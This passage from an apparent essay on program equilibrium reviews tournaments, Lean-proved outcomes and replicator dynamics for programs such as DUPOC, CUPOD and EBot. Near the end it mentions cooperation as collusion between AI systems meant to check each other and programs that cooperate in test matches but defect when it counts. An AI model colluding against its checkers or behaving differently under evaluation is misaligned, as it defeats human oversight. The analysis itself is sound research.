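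The programs used their partner's code most in the first of the ten rounds of writing, and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, settling on variants of tit for tat. The model could base its programs on the partner's code, as Danielson did, or on past moves, as in Axelrod's tournaments, and it came to favor past moves. This may partly reflect its training data, which would have contained a lot about tit for tat. The choice was also sensible, since the agents had already seen their partner's previous program and the matches were long enough for retaliation to work.

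The researchers therefore added a less familiar game, the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of that player's colour. The programs for this game became more complicated over most of the run. One deceptive agent wrote a program that listed its possible moves, simulated a greedy reply to each, and chose the move with the best result.

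Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs between the three types in replicator dynamics to see which aims would spread. In the Coin Game, payoff maximizers took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on its starting mixture. The cooperative agents resemble Gauthier's constrained maximizers in refusing to exploit anyone, so their survival in the prisoner's dilemma gives his view mild support. But the study cannot rank CC against RC, because its types are instructions to a program's author instead of fixed rules, and none of them told the agent to cooperate unconditionally.

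Elizaveta Tennant and her co-authors gave learning agents rewards based on moral theories. Some agents, for example, are rewarded for the total payoff of both players, and others are penalised for defecting on a partner that has just cooperated. The agents play repeatedly and adjust their behaviour to the rewards, but they cannot read each other's code. The experiments address a different question from Danielson's, because the moral standard is already part of the agents' rewards. An agent rewarded for the total payoff gets 4 from mutual cooperation and 3 from exploiting its partner, so it needs no constraint to cooperate with a cooperator.

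### Outcomes established by proof

The tournaments described so far ran programs to find out what they do. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved the outcomes of single-round matches and had the proof checker Lean verify every step. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean code. This method suits programs such as DUPOC, which searches for a proof that its partner will cooperate and cooperates if it finds one, because running such searches in full would be far too slow.

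One result concerns DUPOC's mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open what happens when the two meet. The solution uses the fact that nothing in either program refers to payoffs, so C and D are merely labels:

1. Exchanging C and D throughout DUPOC's text produces CUPOD, and the reverse.
2. The same exchange turns any proof about the programs into another valid proof of equal length. Exchanging the labels in both programs therefore reverses both of their moves.
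3. When DUPOC meets CUPOD, the exchange only makes the two programs trade places. Since it also reverses their moves, one must be cooperating and the other defecting.
4. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

Two copies of CUPOD defect on each other for the same reason that two copies of DUPOC cooperate. Yet CUPOD seems the more generous program, since it cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect.

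For their main experiments, Duclaux and colleagues used a library of eight programs. Three of them, DBot, EBot and OBot, are apparently entries D, E and O from the 2013 tournament. In the published outcomes, OBot cooperates only with UC, as Quinn's program did, and EBot makes the same moves as RC1, the simple version of RC that tests its partners on UC and UD. TitForTatBot copies whatever its partner would do to a UC, so like program X it defects against any program that exploits a UC. The table gives each program's total against all eight, including its own copy, reconstructed from the published outcomes with the payoffs used here.

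| Program | Rule | Total |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | cooperate if it can prove that the partner will | 17 |
| TitForTatBot | do what the partner would do to a UC | 15 |
| OBot | cooperate only with UC | 15 |
| UD | always defect | 12 |
| EBot | act like RC1 | 11 |
| CUPOD | cooperate unless it can prove that the partner will defect | 11 |
| UC | always cooperate | 10 |
| DBot | defect on those who would cooperate with UD, otherwise cooperate | 6 |

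Danielson's order is almost reversed. DUPOC, a version of CC, comes first, and EBot, the program closest to RC, finishes behind UD, which always defects. EBot gets 3 points from UC, as RC should, but nothing from three other programs. OBot fools it, TitForTatBot punishes it for exploiting UC, and DUPOC defects on it. Whether EBot finishes behind UD depends on the payoffs. With the paper's values of 3, 2, 0 and −1, EBot would beat UD by 7 to 6, but DUPOC would still lead with 15.

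DUPOC's defection against EBot also rests on an assumption. EBot cooperates with DUPOC only because DUPOC defects against UD, and DUPOC defects against UD because it searches for a proof that UD cooperates and finds none. To predict EBot's move, DUPOC would therefore have to prove, within its length limit, that one of its own searches fails. Nobody knows whether it can. Duclaux and colleagues assume by default that it cannot, and check the other case separately. If DUPOC could find such proofs, it would cooperate with both EBot and DBot. EBot would then have 13 points, one more than UD, and DUPOC would tie for first place with 15.

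The same unsolved problem affects PrudentBot, the proof-based program closest to RC. When proof length is limited, two PrudentBots defect against each other under the default assumption, and so do PrudentBot and DUPOC. Both pairs cooperate if the necessary proofs fit within the limit. RC's good scores in the four-agent line-up depended on cooperating with other RC agents, and it is still uncertain whether PrudentBot cooperates with other PrudentBots.

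Selection favoured conditional cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues started replicator dynamics from many random mixtures of the eight programs, and every population ended in full cooperation. Sometimes only DUPOC survived, but usually it coexisted with UC and TitForTatBot, since all three cooperate with one another. When the researchers repeated the test with a library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. When they assumed instead that the disputed proofs do fit, 95.9% of populations drawn from the original library did so.

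UCs can survive in these populations because the programs that exploit them have died out. In the four-agent model, by contrast, RC exploited them and ended with the largest share. The results differ largely because the model assumed an RC that always judged its partners correctly, whereas EBot judges them by two sample matches.

### When programs only partly know each other

Gauthier had conceded that people are translucent rather than transparent, but he did not say how translucent they need to be. Duclaux and colleagues quantified this requirement for their programs. Each program receives a list of probabilities for which program its partner might be, instead of the partner's code. It cooperates if the chance of facing a partner with which it would cooperate reaches a set level, which the researchers call caution. Suppose DUPOC's list gives a 70% chance that its partner is another DUPOC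 and a 30% chance that it is UD. DUPOC cooperates if its caution is 0.6 and defects if its caution is 0.8.

Transparency is the share of a program's initial uncertainty about its partner's identity that the information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In one version of the experiment, partners were hard to tell apart if they behaved alike, and in the other, if their code looked alike. The researchers tested 101 levels of transparency at each of nine levels of caution.

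Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, every population ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. Less cautious programs cooperated at lower transparency, and at a caution of 0.5 the threshold was 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. Below the threshold, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

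This supports Gauthier's weaker claim that constrained maximizers can succeed if they recognise one another well enough. The exact thresholds are specific to this library and these payoffs, and if the disputed proofs do fit, there is no longer a single threshold. More cooperation is also not always desirable. According to Duclaux and colleagues, it can represent collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other.

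They also proved that some kinds of information do not help. Suppose a designer can always replace a program with one that looks the same to its partner but makes a different move. The partner's response cannot depend on the replacement, so defecting is again worth an extra point, and the only stable outcome (without randomising) is mutual defection. This could happen if the partner saw only how a program behaved in a set of test matches, because a designer could then submit a program that cooperated in all the tests and defected in the match that counted.
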